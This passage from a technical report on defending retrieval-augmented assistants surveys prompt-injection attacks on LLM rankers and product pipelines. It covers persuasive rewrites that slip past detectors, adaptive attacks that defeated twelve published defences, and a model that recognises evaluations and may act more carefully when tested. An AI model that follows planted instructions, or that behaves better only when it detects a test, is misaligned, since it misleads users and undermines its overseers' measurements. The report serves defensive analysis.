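The order of the candidates can also affect the ranking. *Ranked by Position* (2026) describes a test on film recommendations in which an attacker tried 50 orders of the same list and brought 12% of the target films into a listwise reranker's top five, compared with none for a reranker designed to ignore order. A reviewer usually can't set the order directly, but the first search often sets it using similarity scores, which the reviewer can influence.

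Pointwise scoring avoids these effects, but a relevance score is not a safety check, because a relevant passage can also bring unwanted text into the prompt. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) added a random unrelated sentence to relevant passages, and GPT-4o rated 98% of the altered passages highly or perfectly relevant. These ratings are defensible, since the passages still answered the question.

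### Commands in candidate documents

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two types of injected command against rankers. One gave the model a different task, while the other kept the ranking task but redefined what counted as relevant. They put a command into a document the model had not chosen and measured how often the model then chose that document. Both types succeeded in 97–100% of pairwise and setwise trials on GPT-4.1-mini.

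Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated these experiments and added more models. Both groups used web-search questions with human relevance judgements from TREC-DL 2019 and 2020, two standard test collections. The second group ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, method and command. Its pairwise and setwise success rates differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average. The listwise rates differed more, mainly because one of the original commands contained an error. The commands also worked nearly as well on four specialist collections covering subjects such as medicine and fact checking.

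Yin and colleagues used nDCG@10 to measure how bad a model's search results become under attack, since a high success rate shows only that the model changes its choices. The metric adds up the human relevance grades of the top ten results, giving higher positions more weight, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. A keyword search supplied 100 candidates for each question, and the models reranked them setwise, four at a time. The table gives some of the results on TREC-DL 2019, with each model's lowest score across the four attacks tested.

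| Model | No injection | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.179 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 |

The keyword search alone scored 0.506, so under attack the first three models made the results much worse than no reranking at all.

However, the researchers had injected a command into every candidate that human judges had marked as not relevant. A real attacker would need to know which candidates those were and be able to edit all of them, and Yin and colleagues say such conditions are often unlikely in practice. A customer of the retailer, for example, can edit only their own reviews. The success-rate trials are closer to that situation because they put a command in only one document, although they assume the document has already reached the ranker.

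### Why larger models were often easier to hijack

Within a model family, attacks usually succeeded more often on larger models. In pairwise ranking on TREC-DL 2019, the command that redefined relevance succeeded in 3% of trials on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 8% with 8 billion, 98% with 14 billion and 95% with 32 billion. Qian and colleagues, who first reported the pattern, call it paradoxical. They attribute the vulnerability to the way models follow instructions, but they don't explain why it should grow with size. Keuper, discussing AI-written paper reviews, speculates that models that are better at following instructions are easier to manipulate, which would also fit these results.

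One exception is the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which followed the same command in 75% of trials. A model can also appear resistant because it performs poorly even without an attack. Gemma-3-1B's scores hardly changed under attack, but it had scored only 0.233 without one because it often failed to give a valid answer. The success rates are stronger evidence than nDCG@10, which exaggerates the effect of size because a better ranker has more points to lose. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for newer models trained against injection.

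The commands succeeded in at most 6.3% of pairwise and setwise trials on Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole input in both directions, and its decoder then writes the answer. Most current language models are decoder-only. They process text from left to right, so each token's representation depends only on what came before it.

Yin and colleagues conjecture that processing the input in both directions makes a model less likely to favour instructions near the end of the prompt. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training to restore missing stretches of text may help it detect passages that don't fit their context. Their experiments don't isolate either cause. Flan-T5 was the only encoder-decoder family they tested, and its training data also differs from that of the other models. It may simply be worse at following instructions. It never produced a valid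 listwise ranking, even without an attack. The researchers also didn't test an attack designed for Flan-T5.

Flan-T5-XL and Llama-3.1-8B ranked clean documents equally well; both scored 0.695. A developer who needs only a setwise reranker might therefore gain some protection against prompt injection by using Flan-T5-XL, with little loss in quality.

### The whole pipeline

A planted text that does well at retrieval can still fail at reranking. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a small reranker, which they had trained only on ordinary documents and not on attacks, to a RAG system that answered questions with Llama3-8B. The success rate of the attack from Zou and colleagues fell from 73% to 35%, and that of a plain injected command fell from 67% to 2%. Some of the reduction may have come from another step, because the researchers also added the user's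 question to every candidate before reranking, which removed an advantage that planted texts often have. When they designed an attack with the reranker in mind, it was effective again.

Chunking can also weaken an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) cut hostile documents from three earlier attacks into small chunks. The best chunk typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity score, but documents designed to survive the cuts kept 81%. Chunking would do little to protect the retailer, because most reviews already fit in one chunk.

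*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the ranking study, tracked altered Amazon product listings through a complete pipeline. A search chose ten listings, a listwise reranker kept five, and a model recommended three. The attacker altered the listing that had originally ranked last of the ten.

When the researchers guaranteed that the search would find the listing, a command embedded in it got it recommended in 41–46% of trials. In the complete pipeline, the rate fell to about 15%. The command had made the listing match the shopper's question less closely, so about 40% of the altered listings no longer reached the reranker.

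Persuasive rewrites, which another language model had revised repeatedly to improve the product's position, did much better than commands. The two most successful methods got the listing recommended in about 47% and 54% of trials. The rewrites stayed on the subject of the question, so the search usually kept them, and with one method it moved the listing up. One model, Qwen3-8B, did both the reranking and the recommending. The researchers chose it partly because it was known to be vulnerable, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems. But a plausible cause of the difference between commands and persuasion is that a relevance search favours text about the question, which doesn't depend on the model.

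### Why persuasive prose is harder to exclude

An honest kettle reviewer has no reason to give an AI system orders, so a detector can treat any such sentence as suspicious. Dishonest persuasion has no equally clear sign, because honest sellers also compare their products with rivals and quote satisfied customers, and a ranker is supposed to consider what they say. A true claim that a kettle boils faster than its competitors may be worded exactly like a false one.

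General-purpose detectors therefore tend to miss persuasion. In the product-listing experiments by Yin and colleagues, Meta's Prompt Guard caught roughly nine in ten embedded commands but almost none of the persuasive rewrites. After the researchers trained it on examples from the same attack methods, it caught nearly all of the rewrites. Those methods evidently produce a recognisable style, but a detector trained on that style may miss persuasion written in another way.

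*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for persuasion. A language model scores each listing for appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a narrative that steers the reader towards a conclusion. Two simpler checks look for unnatural text and inflated relevance. The system moves flagged listings down the ranking and records the reason.

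The researchers tested it on 1,152 attack texts for products and web pages. It detected 90% of those written as step-by-step arguments and 96% of those written to look like reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. A filter for unnatural language caught only 3–5% of the same attacks because they were fluent, and a safety classifier caught under 1% because they contained nothing harmful.

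Rewording or shortening every listing before ranking also blocked most attacks, but it harmed honest sellers more. In a smaller comparison, those methods pushed 4.0–4.5% of honest sellers' items out of the top three, while SCI-Defense pushed out 0.6%.

These results partly reflect the attacks chosen. The attack texts had a median length of 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest ones, and a simple length limit caught 80–87% of them. When the researchers cut the attacks to the length of honest texts, they reached the top three in only 17.5–19% of cases, down from 51%, but SCI-Defense at its normal setting stopped few of those that still succeeded. It also caught a smaller share of attacks on web pages (50% and 77% for the two types) than on Amazon products (98% and 100%), perhaps because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

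The judge is also a language model that processes the seller's text, so it may be open to the same kind of hijack as the classifiers that label reviews. Yu and colleagues left a full test against attackers who know the judge's criteria to future work. They did test 120 texts that make a product seem relevant without arguing for it, such as descriptions that claim it suits every user and setting. SCI-Defense flagged one of these texts, and 21 improved the product's rank. The researchers suggest checking such claims against the product catalogue, which would add evidence that the seller didn't write. Another option is to limit how much any one author can contribute to the result, however persuasive their text is.

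## Classifiers that look for injected instructions

A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to contain instructions meant for a model. Ordinary code then acts on the estimate. The detector checks the incoming text, unlike confidence alarms on label classifiers, which check a model's answer.

### From training examples to an alarm

A developer collects harmless texts and texts with injections, labels them, and trains a classifier to give the injected ones higher scores. In use, the detector gives each chunk $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the code raises an alarm when

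$$s(x)\ge\tau$$

The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. If few of them contain commands, the classifier may learn to treat certain words as proof of an attack. It could then flag a customer review that advises buyers to ignore the manual and fill the kettle only halfway. Researchers test for this mistake with collections such as NotInject, which contains 339 harmless texts that use words common in attacks.

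After an alarm, the code can block the chunk, strip out the suspicious sentences or flag the chunk for a person to check. Blocking is simplest, but it discards any honest complaint in the same review. Stripping keeps the complaint, but only if the detector can tell where the injection starts and ends. Flagging loses nothing but takes staff time, and the retailer still has to decide whether the assistant may use the chunk before someone has checked it.

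The threshold $\tau$ determines how many harmless chunks are treated this way. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a detector's ability to rank attacks above harmless text from its ability to make acceptable decisions at one fixed threshold. A detector can rank well and still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable. Confidence alarms with a high AUROC missed most hijacks for the same reason.

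Setting a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of harmless text. In *PVDetector* (2026), a study of detectors for single-purpose agents, the researchers chose thresholds that kept false positives to at most 1% on 100 harmless queries. Suppose a company does this and allows one false alarm among its 100 examples. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 2% is then

$$0.98^{100}+100\,(0.02)(0.98)^{99}\approx 0.40$$

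This is the probability that a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate of 2% would flag no more than one of the 100 examples by chance. The researchers measured the actual rates on their remaining queries. A company that skips this second step could easily get twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and trained models

The simplest detectors are pattern rules. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses 26 of them as its baseline, written as regular expressions (search patterns for strings of characters). Rules are fast, and staff can see exactly why one fired, but an attacker can get past a rule by rewording the text. Rules should do best on text like the study's 80 test documents, whose 30 injections come in five deliberately blatant styles.

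Small trained classifiers can recognise injected instructions whose wording isn't listed in any rule, and they need little enough computation to run on every chunk. Meta's Prompt Guard is one, and the security company Protect AI offers another. Both are adapted versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018 that analyses text but doesn't write it. Because these classifiers are trained on past attacks, they may miss a new style of attack.

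A developer can instead ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. The model needs no special training and can take context into account, but it costs more per chunk, and an injection might hijack it too.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared judges with a small trained detector on web pages. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the leading models, at 3.8–4.8%, with an F1 of 84–87. The small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, beat every judge on F1, scoring 98 on raw HTML and 93 on two simplified versions of the pages, with false-positive rates between 1.4% and 7.4%. The detector's name suggests that it comes from the same project as the benchmark, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with this kind of test.

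The last approach is to train the main model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads. OpenAI does this with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections. This doesn't discard any text, so an honest review still reaches the model in full. But it raises no alarm, so if the model follows an injection, nobody may notice.

A model that can detect an injection can still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* tested fifteen models on the same pages twice, once with a request to detect injections and once with an ordinary task. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

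A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. With little extra computation, a developer could run the model once as a detector and have code withhold every page it flagged. That step would have stopped about three-quarters of the injections that these models followed. It would also withhold some harmless pages, and an attacker who knew about it could write text to deceive the detector as well.

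### When almost every chunk is harmless

Suppose injections are ten times rarer than in the earlier example of 100,000 reviews, so that 100 of the retailer's 1,000,000 chunks are malicious. With the same detection rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still catches 95 injections but now flags 9,999 harmless chunks. In general, if a share $\pi$ of chunks is malicious, $t$ is the true-positive rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

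$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table shows the result for false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Injections caught | 95 | 95 |
| Injections missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8.7% |

At one minute per alarm, staff would need about 168 hours to review the first detector's alarms, and only about one alarm in 106 would be a real injection. Reducing false positives tenfold makes the job manageable, but more than nine in ten alarms are still false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless chunk in 10,500. A stricter threshold normally catches fewer attacks, so a real detector would probably not keep the 95% detection rate that the table assumes at 0.1% false positives.

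At the rates in *BrowseSafe++*, the same million chunks would produce at least 13,000 false alarms from the small detector and 37,000 from Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews differ from web pages, so the real numbers could be higher or lower.

Blocking automatically saves staff time, but users lose harmless content when the detector is wrong. If the assistant reads five harmless chunks for each of Dana's questions and the detector's errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% removes at least one chunk from about 5% of her questions. At the same rate, an agent that reads 20 harmless tool outputs per task would have at least one blocked in about 18% of its tasks.

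Benchmarks can hide this problem because such a large share of their texts are attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates published detectors on several test sets, including BIPIA, which has 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts. On BIPIA, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 2,300 correct alarms and 12 false ones. More than 99% of its alarms would be correct, compared with under 1% in the retailer's collection.

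The study therefore reports how many attacks each detector catches when its threshold allows 1% false positives. It sets that threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for the evaluation, which it acknowledges favours the detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) similarly criticises reporting a single F1 score on texts that resemble the training data. It compares seven detectors with a set of rules and includes harmless texts chosen to provoke false alarms, so its false-positive rates do not estimate what a company would see in normal use.

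A small test set can't confirm a very low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of $n$ harmless texts, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is still about $3/n$. With no false positives, the limit would be nearly 0.9% for the 339 injection-free tool outputs in *Passing the Test You Trained On* and about 0.04% for the study's 7,504 general texts, such as emails and web pages. But general text may resemble the retailer's reviews less closely than the retailer's past data does, so the best test is a large sample of the retailer's own harmless chunks.

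### How common injections are

One malicious chunk in 10,000 is probably an overestimate for most ordinary collections. Lin found 18 papers with hidden instructions on arXiv, which has more than two million papers. That is less than one in 100,000, although the true rate is probably higher. At one in 100,000, with a 1% false positive rate, only about one in a thousand of the detector's alarms would be real.

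The rate may be rising. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents this way. The few recorded incidents can't be used to estimate a rate per chunk, because most planted text may never cause an incident that anybody notices.

An average rate is also a poor guide to a collection that someone has chosen to attack. PoisonedRAG needed only five planted passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million, or about one in 540,000. Those passages contained false claims rather than commands, but the same arithmetic applies to any text written to reach the top results. Planted passages can therefore control an answer even when they are far too rare for a detector's alarms to be reliable.

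The rate also depends on when the detector runs. At indexing it must judge a million mostly harmless chunks, while at retrieval it judges only the chunks that the search returns. If an attacker has tuned a text to Dana's question, that text will be one of perhaps five chunks retrieved. An alarm at retrieval is therefore more likely to be real during an attack, although on most days every alarm will be false.

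### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows about the detector can lower its detection rate, which this section has so far treated as fixed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much such attackers could weaken twelve published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that those rates came from testing with fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated ones.

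For each defence, they chose from several kinds of automated attack the one they expected to work best, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They allowed the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

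Two of the defences address jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited content from a model. Automated attacks beat both of them at least 96% of the time. The table covers the ten that address prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
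| StruQ | Trains the main model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the main model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
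| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The markers and rules that Yao and colleagues tested on news articles resemble Spotlighting, so the hijack rates of 1–3% in those tests could rise just as sharply against an attacker who kept trying.

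Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. A detector that flagged them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary business writing. The detectors in this study already had more false positives than the other defences, which left little room to make them stricter.

Readers can't rank the defences by the rates in the table, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test, and the attacker's goal differed between tests. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model produce a chosen phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to delete a file.

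The automated attacker saw each detector's score and could adjust the text accordingly, while a customer who posts a review gets no such feedback, so the automated results may overstate the risk from such a customer. The human results partly address this concern, because participants had only limited information yet produced 123 successful injections against detectors even under the strictest setting. On a selected subset of scenarios, people collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted as broken if just one of hundreds of people succeeded, so these results show that the defences can fail, but not how likely a typical attacker is to succeed in a single attempt.

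### How researchers test RAG defences

Few defences for RAG systems have faced this kind of test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers that proposed and measured a defence, with at least two people classifying each paper. Only 11 papers let the simulated attacker make several queries and adjust them in response to the system's answers. Another 51 allowed a single query, and 25 modelled no interactive queries.

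The figure of 11 understates how well injection defences are tested. Someone who plants a document may never query the system, so a test can be adaptive without repeated queries if the tester designs the document to get past the defence. The survey also rated adaptive testing more broadly, and rated 48 of the 118 papers (41%) as being of little concern. The share was 51% among the 47 papers on poisoning, injection and source tracing, so by this measure about half of the most relevant papers test adaptive attacks reasonably well.

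Detectors can perform far worse against attackers who adapt to them. One guardrail in the survey caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but no one had tested it against an adaptive attacker. In another study, an attacker with full access to the system raised the share of planted documents that a detector missed to about 96%.

Liu and colleagues found that 108 of the 118 papers reported an improvement in protection. They attribute this partly to researchers almost always testing their own defences against attacks they had set up themselves. Also, 72 papers gave no adequate measure of statistical uncertainty. Journals and conferences may also prefer positive results, so the 92% success rate among published defences is a poor guide to how well the next one a retailer installs will work.

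### Injection scores of current models

Nasr and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones much harder against injection. The 2025 paper noted that one kind of training, which continually generates new attacks while the model learns, had a better record in image recognition. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red follows that idea and seems to have worked, at least against the attacks in OpenAI's tests.

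OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to direct attacks rose less, to 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives similar figures for the other GPT-5.6 models, which failed on 2.9–3.3% of indirect attacks. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October 2026.

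These are averages over single attempts, and an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For GPT-6 Astra, $p$ is 0.21%, which would give about 3% after 15 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so developers also measure repeated attacks directly. The table lists the two kinds of result separately and includes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

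| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
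| The same, without extra safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, benchmarked GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from earlier public competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something harmful, such as steal data or make an unauthorised payment. The success rate was 8.5%, less than a third of the previous model's. However, people wrote these attacks against other models, so attacks designed for GPT-6 Astra might succeed more often.

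Claude's vulnerability depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed. In the graphical interface, success rose with repetition, but more slowly than the formula predicts. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have exceeded 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Most likely, some scenarios were easy to attack and others were almost impossible to attack successfully. Opus 4.6 is several generations old, and Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

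Attacks are improving, which complicates these comparisons. GPT-Red, an automated attacker, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers, on scenarios from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). A year earlier, people had done better than the automated search in experiments by Nasr and colleagues. The studies differ too much to measure the trend, but a defender can no longer assume that a strong attack requires a skilled person.

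Newer models don't always resist every kind of attack better than older ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks before it adjusted the GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its resistance in ordinary use.

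A score on one kind of injection also may not carry over to another. OpenAI's indirect tests measure whether planted instructions redirect an agent beyond the user's request. The note that so often hijacked GPT-6 Luna on news articles contained a false label but no new task. A model can be very good at refusing injected instructions and still accept false claims in the same content.

### What theory rules out

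Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that even a better filter could not catch everything. They show that deciding whether to permit a text based on its meaning is an undecidable problem, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every possible text.

No censor can judge every text correctly, because a text can contain a program. The program might perform some calculation and then print a forbidden instruction, so that the instruction appears only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish, and a censor that always judged such texts correctly would have to do this.

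This argument assumes that programs can run for any length of time and that the censor must never make a mistake. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each answer, so a defender could in principle run a copy of the model on a text and see what the copy does. A filter can also avoid the problem by accepting some false positives. The retailer would lose very little if it rejected every kettle review that contained a program.

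Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion for filters with limited computing power. They assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard and that the filter can do less computation than the model it protects. Under those assumptions, they prove that for some models an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker hides the instruction in a puzzle that takes a known amount of work to solve, which the model has enough computing power to do but the filter doesn't.

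The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that the retailer's assistant is one of them. Neither paper gives a success rate for a customer who types a command into a review, and neither implies that detectors fail against attacks in plain language. Both focus on harmful content, a slightly different problem from instructions planted in documents. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, readable prose was enough to get past the detectors. The detectors therefore failed for a more ordinary reason, which was that they didn't recognise new kinds of attack. Better training could reduce those failures even if perfect detection is impossible.

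### Do filters still help?

Defenders can accept that filters are imperfect and still argue that they stop common attacks, make others harder and alert staff. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They describe detectors as limited but useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

The claim about common attacks has the best support. Prompt Guard caught about nine in ten of the commands that Yin and colleagues embedded in product listings, and the models in *BrowseSafe++* detected most of the injections they later followed. Most people who plant text in reviews will probably copy a known attack, so a retailer has good reason to block those attacks if it can do so cheaply.

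The evidence on how much effort an attacker needs is more mixed. Extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is an obstacle but still leaves a persistent attacker with better than even odds. Repeated attempts on a live system can also be hard to hide. Willison describes an experiment in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running on the same model to leak a secret. None succeeded, and the volume of messages got the agent's Google account suspended. The experiment tested a trained model with written rules, though, not a separate detector.

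Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard are free to download, so an attacker can test a text in private until it passes and then post it once. Keeping the detector's scores secret doesn't prevent this if the attacker has a copy. A detector that the retailer trained on its own data would be harder to test against in this way, although the participants in the human competition succeeded with little feedback.

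Alerts are useful only if staff have time to read them. If one chunk in 10,000 is malicious and 1% of harmless chunks trigger an alert, staff would soon learn to ignore alerts. Code can make alerts more informative by grouping them by customer account. If false alerts were independent, an honest customer with five reviews would trigger three or more only about once in 100,000 cases. One person's reviews share a style, so the true figure would be higher, but several alerts on one account are still much stronger evidence than one. The improvement comes from the account record, which the customer can't alter by changing the review text.

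Willison thinks training has made injection attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. The measurements support that advice. It is reasonable to use a detector to choose which reviews staff check first, since a mistake wastes a few minutes or loses one complaint. But a detector is a poor choice as the only barrier between a planted review and an email containing the recall memo, because the attacker needs to get past it only once.

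## Permission checks on retrieved documents

A permission check can keep the recall memo out of the model's input altogether. Suppose Leo, who works in one of the retailer's shops, asks the assistant whether the kettle has a known fault. Leo may read product reviews, but not support tickets or staff memos. Before the assistant can use a chunk of the recall memo, ordinary code evaluates the access function $g$ introduced earlier:

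$$g(\text{Leo},\ \text{recall memo},\ \text{read},\ \text{policy})=\text{deny}$$

The code identifies Leo by his login and gets the memo's list of permitted readers from the company's records. The model can't change the code, the records or the decision.

### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that makes and enforces access decisions. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have expected it to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

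Checking every access is hard because text can reach a prompt by several routes. A check on the vector search doesn't cover the keyword index, saved answers to earlier questions or the conversation history. Some systems also follow links from the passages they retrieve to related records. In a test included in Liu and colleagues' survey, Thornton scored the risk of reaching forbidden records this way at 0.95 without a defence and 0 with one.

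In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested the same permission filter in two set-ups. The user's own program managed the searches and model calls in one, and the company's server managed them in the other. Neither set-up leaked anything in the tests, but only the server version resists tampering, because a user who controls the program can change it to skip the filtered search.

A language model fails the last requirement because nobody can verify how a model with billions of parameters will respond to every input. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) therefore argues that permission decisions must be deterministic and made outside the model. In *SudoBench* (2026), models that judged permissions themselves failed to refuse 14% of unauthorised requests, even when they had full information about who was allowed to do what.

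### Four ways to write the policy

An access list names the people who may read a particular document. Role-based control assigns permissions by job, so everyone in the support role can read support tickets. Attribute-based control applies a rule to recorded properties of the person, the document and the circumstances, such as a hospital rule about when cardiology nurses may read a patient's record. Relationship-based control grants access through recorded links, so an employee may read a ticket because she belongs to the team that handles it.

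A company can combine these. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), for example, requires both a suitable role and a suitable relationship, and it never reads the text of the request. Access lists are precise but take work to maintain. If 300 memos have 40 readers each, the retailer must keep 12,000 entries correct as staff join, move and leave. Roles need far fewer entries, but they may give some people more access than their work requires.

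### Searching everything, then discarding

A search with permissions has to satisfy two separate conditions. Arceo and Narsing write the set of chunks that it may return as

$$\{d\in D:\ \mathrm{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \wedge\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

Here $D$ is the collection, $q$ is the question, $\theta$ is a relevance threshold, and $P(u,d)$ is the permission decision for user $u$ and document $d$. A relevance search checks only the first condition. The recall memo is probably the best match for Leo's question in the collection, so it would rank first without a permission check.

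The easiest design to build filters documents after an ordinary search. The pipeline fetches candidates from the vector database, checks each one with the permission system, discards those the user can't view, and passes the rest to the model. OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes this as the most common approach. In the guide's example, the search finds three documents for a user called Carl, and the check removes two.

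If the five best matches for Leo's question are three chunks of the recall memo and two support tickets, the code discards all five. Leo then gets an answer based on no documents, even though many reviews describe the fault.

Fetching more candidates can fix this. If $b$ forbidden chunks outrank the $k$-th best chunk that Leo may read, the search must fetch at least

$$m\ge k+b$$

candidates to find all $k$. If the next five matches are reviews, ten candidates are enough. But the developer doesn't know $b$ in advance, because it changes with every user and question.

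Arceo and Narsing measured how much filtering after retrieval can reduce recall at 5, the share of relevant permitted chunks that appear among the five results. Their search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed and then filtered them.

| Chunks in the collection | Recall at 5, filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

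At 50,000 chunks, the user received almost none of the relevant material, although nothing leaked. Recall fell in exact inverse proportion to the size of the collection, as it would if chunks from different departments looked nearly identical in the search. The paper's controlled retrieval tests used artificial vectors with a similarity of about 0.95 between departments, so these figures are probably close to the worst case.

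In another test, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) studied assistants that store information for different audiences and found that filtering after the search gave exactly the same recall at 5 as checking permissions before ranking. At most eight forbidden items competed with the permitted ones, and the search fetched 20 items, more than the 13 the formula requires. A retailer with a few memos among many reviews is closer to this case, while a contractor who may read only a small part of the collection is closer to the earlier test.

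This design also brings forbidden text out of the database. The recall memo passes through the application before the filter removes it, so a log of search results might contain parts of the memo. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval the weakest of the three designs, because if the filter fails, nothing else keeps a forbidden chunk from reaching the model.

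### Applying the condition inside the search

A database can instead apply the permission condition while it searches, which engineers call predicate pushdown. Leo's search then returns the five best reviews, and the memo stays in the database. Arceo and Narsing report that on databases that support predicate pushdown, recall at 5 stays at 1.000 for every collection size.

Perfect recall is not guaranteed, however, because most vector databases don't compare the question with every chunk. A common type of index, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search follows these links towards vectors closer to the question and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. If a user is allowed to read only a few of the vectors, most of those the search checks can be forbidden. If the search skips them, it may lose the links that lead to permitted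 ones.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost of searching an index that contains forbidden vectors as

$$C=a\log N+b'\lambda s+c$$

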